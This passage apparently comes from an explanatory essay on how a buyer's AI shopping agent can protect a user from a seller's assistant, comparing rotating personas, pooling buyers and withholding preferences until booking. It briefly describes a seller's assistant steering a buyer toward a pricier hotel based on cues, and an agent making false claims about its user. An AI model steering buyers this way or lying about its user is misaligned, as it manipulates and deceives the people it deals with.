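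The second design changes the persona from one session to the next. Ana's agent might shop as a student on Monday and as an executive on Tuesday. The assistant would learn little about Ana from either session, and she could compare the results to find products it had left out of one of them. However, advice for a student may be useless to her, and a shop that requires a login could notice that one account keeps describing a different person. Unlike the generic query, rotation also raises a question of honesty, because the agent would be making false claims about its user.

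The third design pools many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a particular person. This would stop a deployer from building a long record of Ana's reactions to prices. It would do little against steering within a single conversation, because the assistant can still show the €310 hotel to a buyer who mentions a board meeting without knowing who she is.

For standard products, the order of the conversation may matter more than any of these designs. Ana's agent could first ask for every hotel that meets a few practical requirements, without describing her or reacting to a price. It could then use everything it knows about her to choose among them privately. She would keep most of the benefit of personal advice, and the seller's assistant would learn her preferences only when she booked. This wouldn't work for a loan or an insurance policy, where the seller needs to know about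 the buyer's finances before making an offer.
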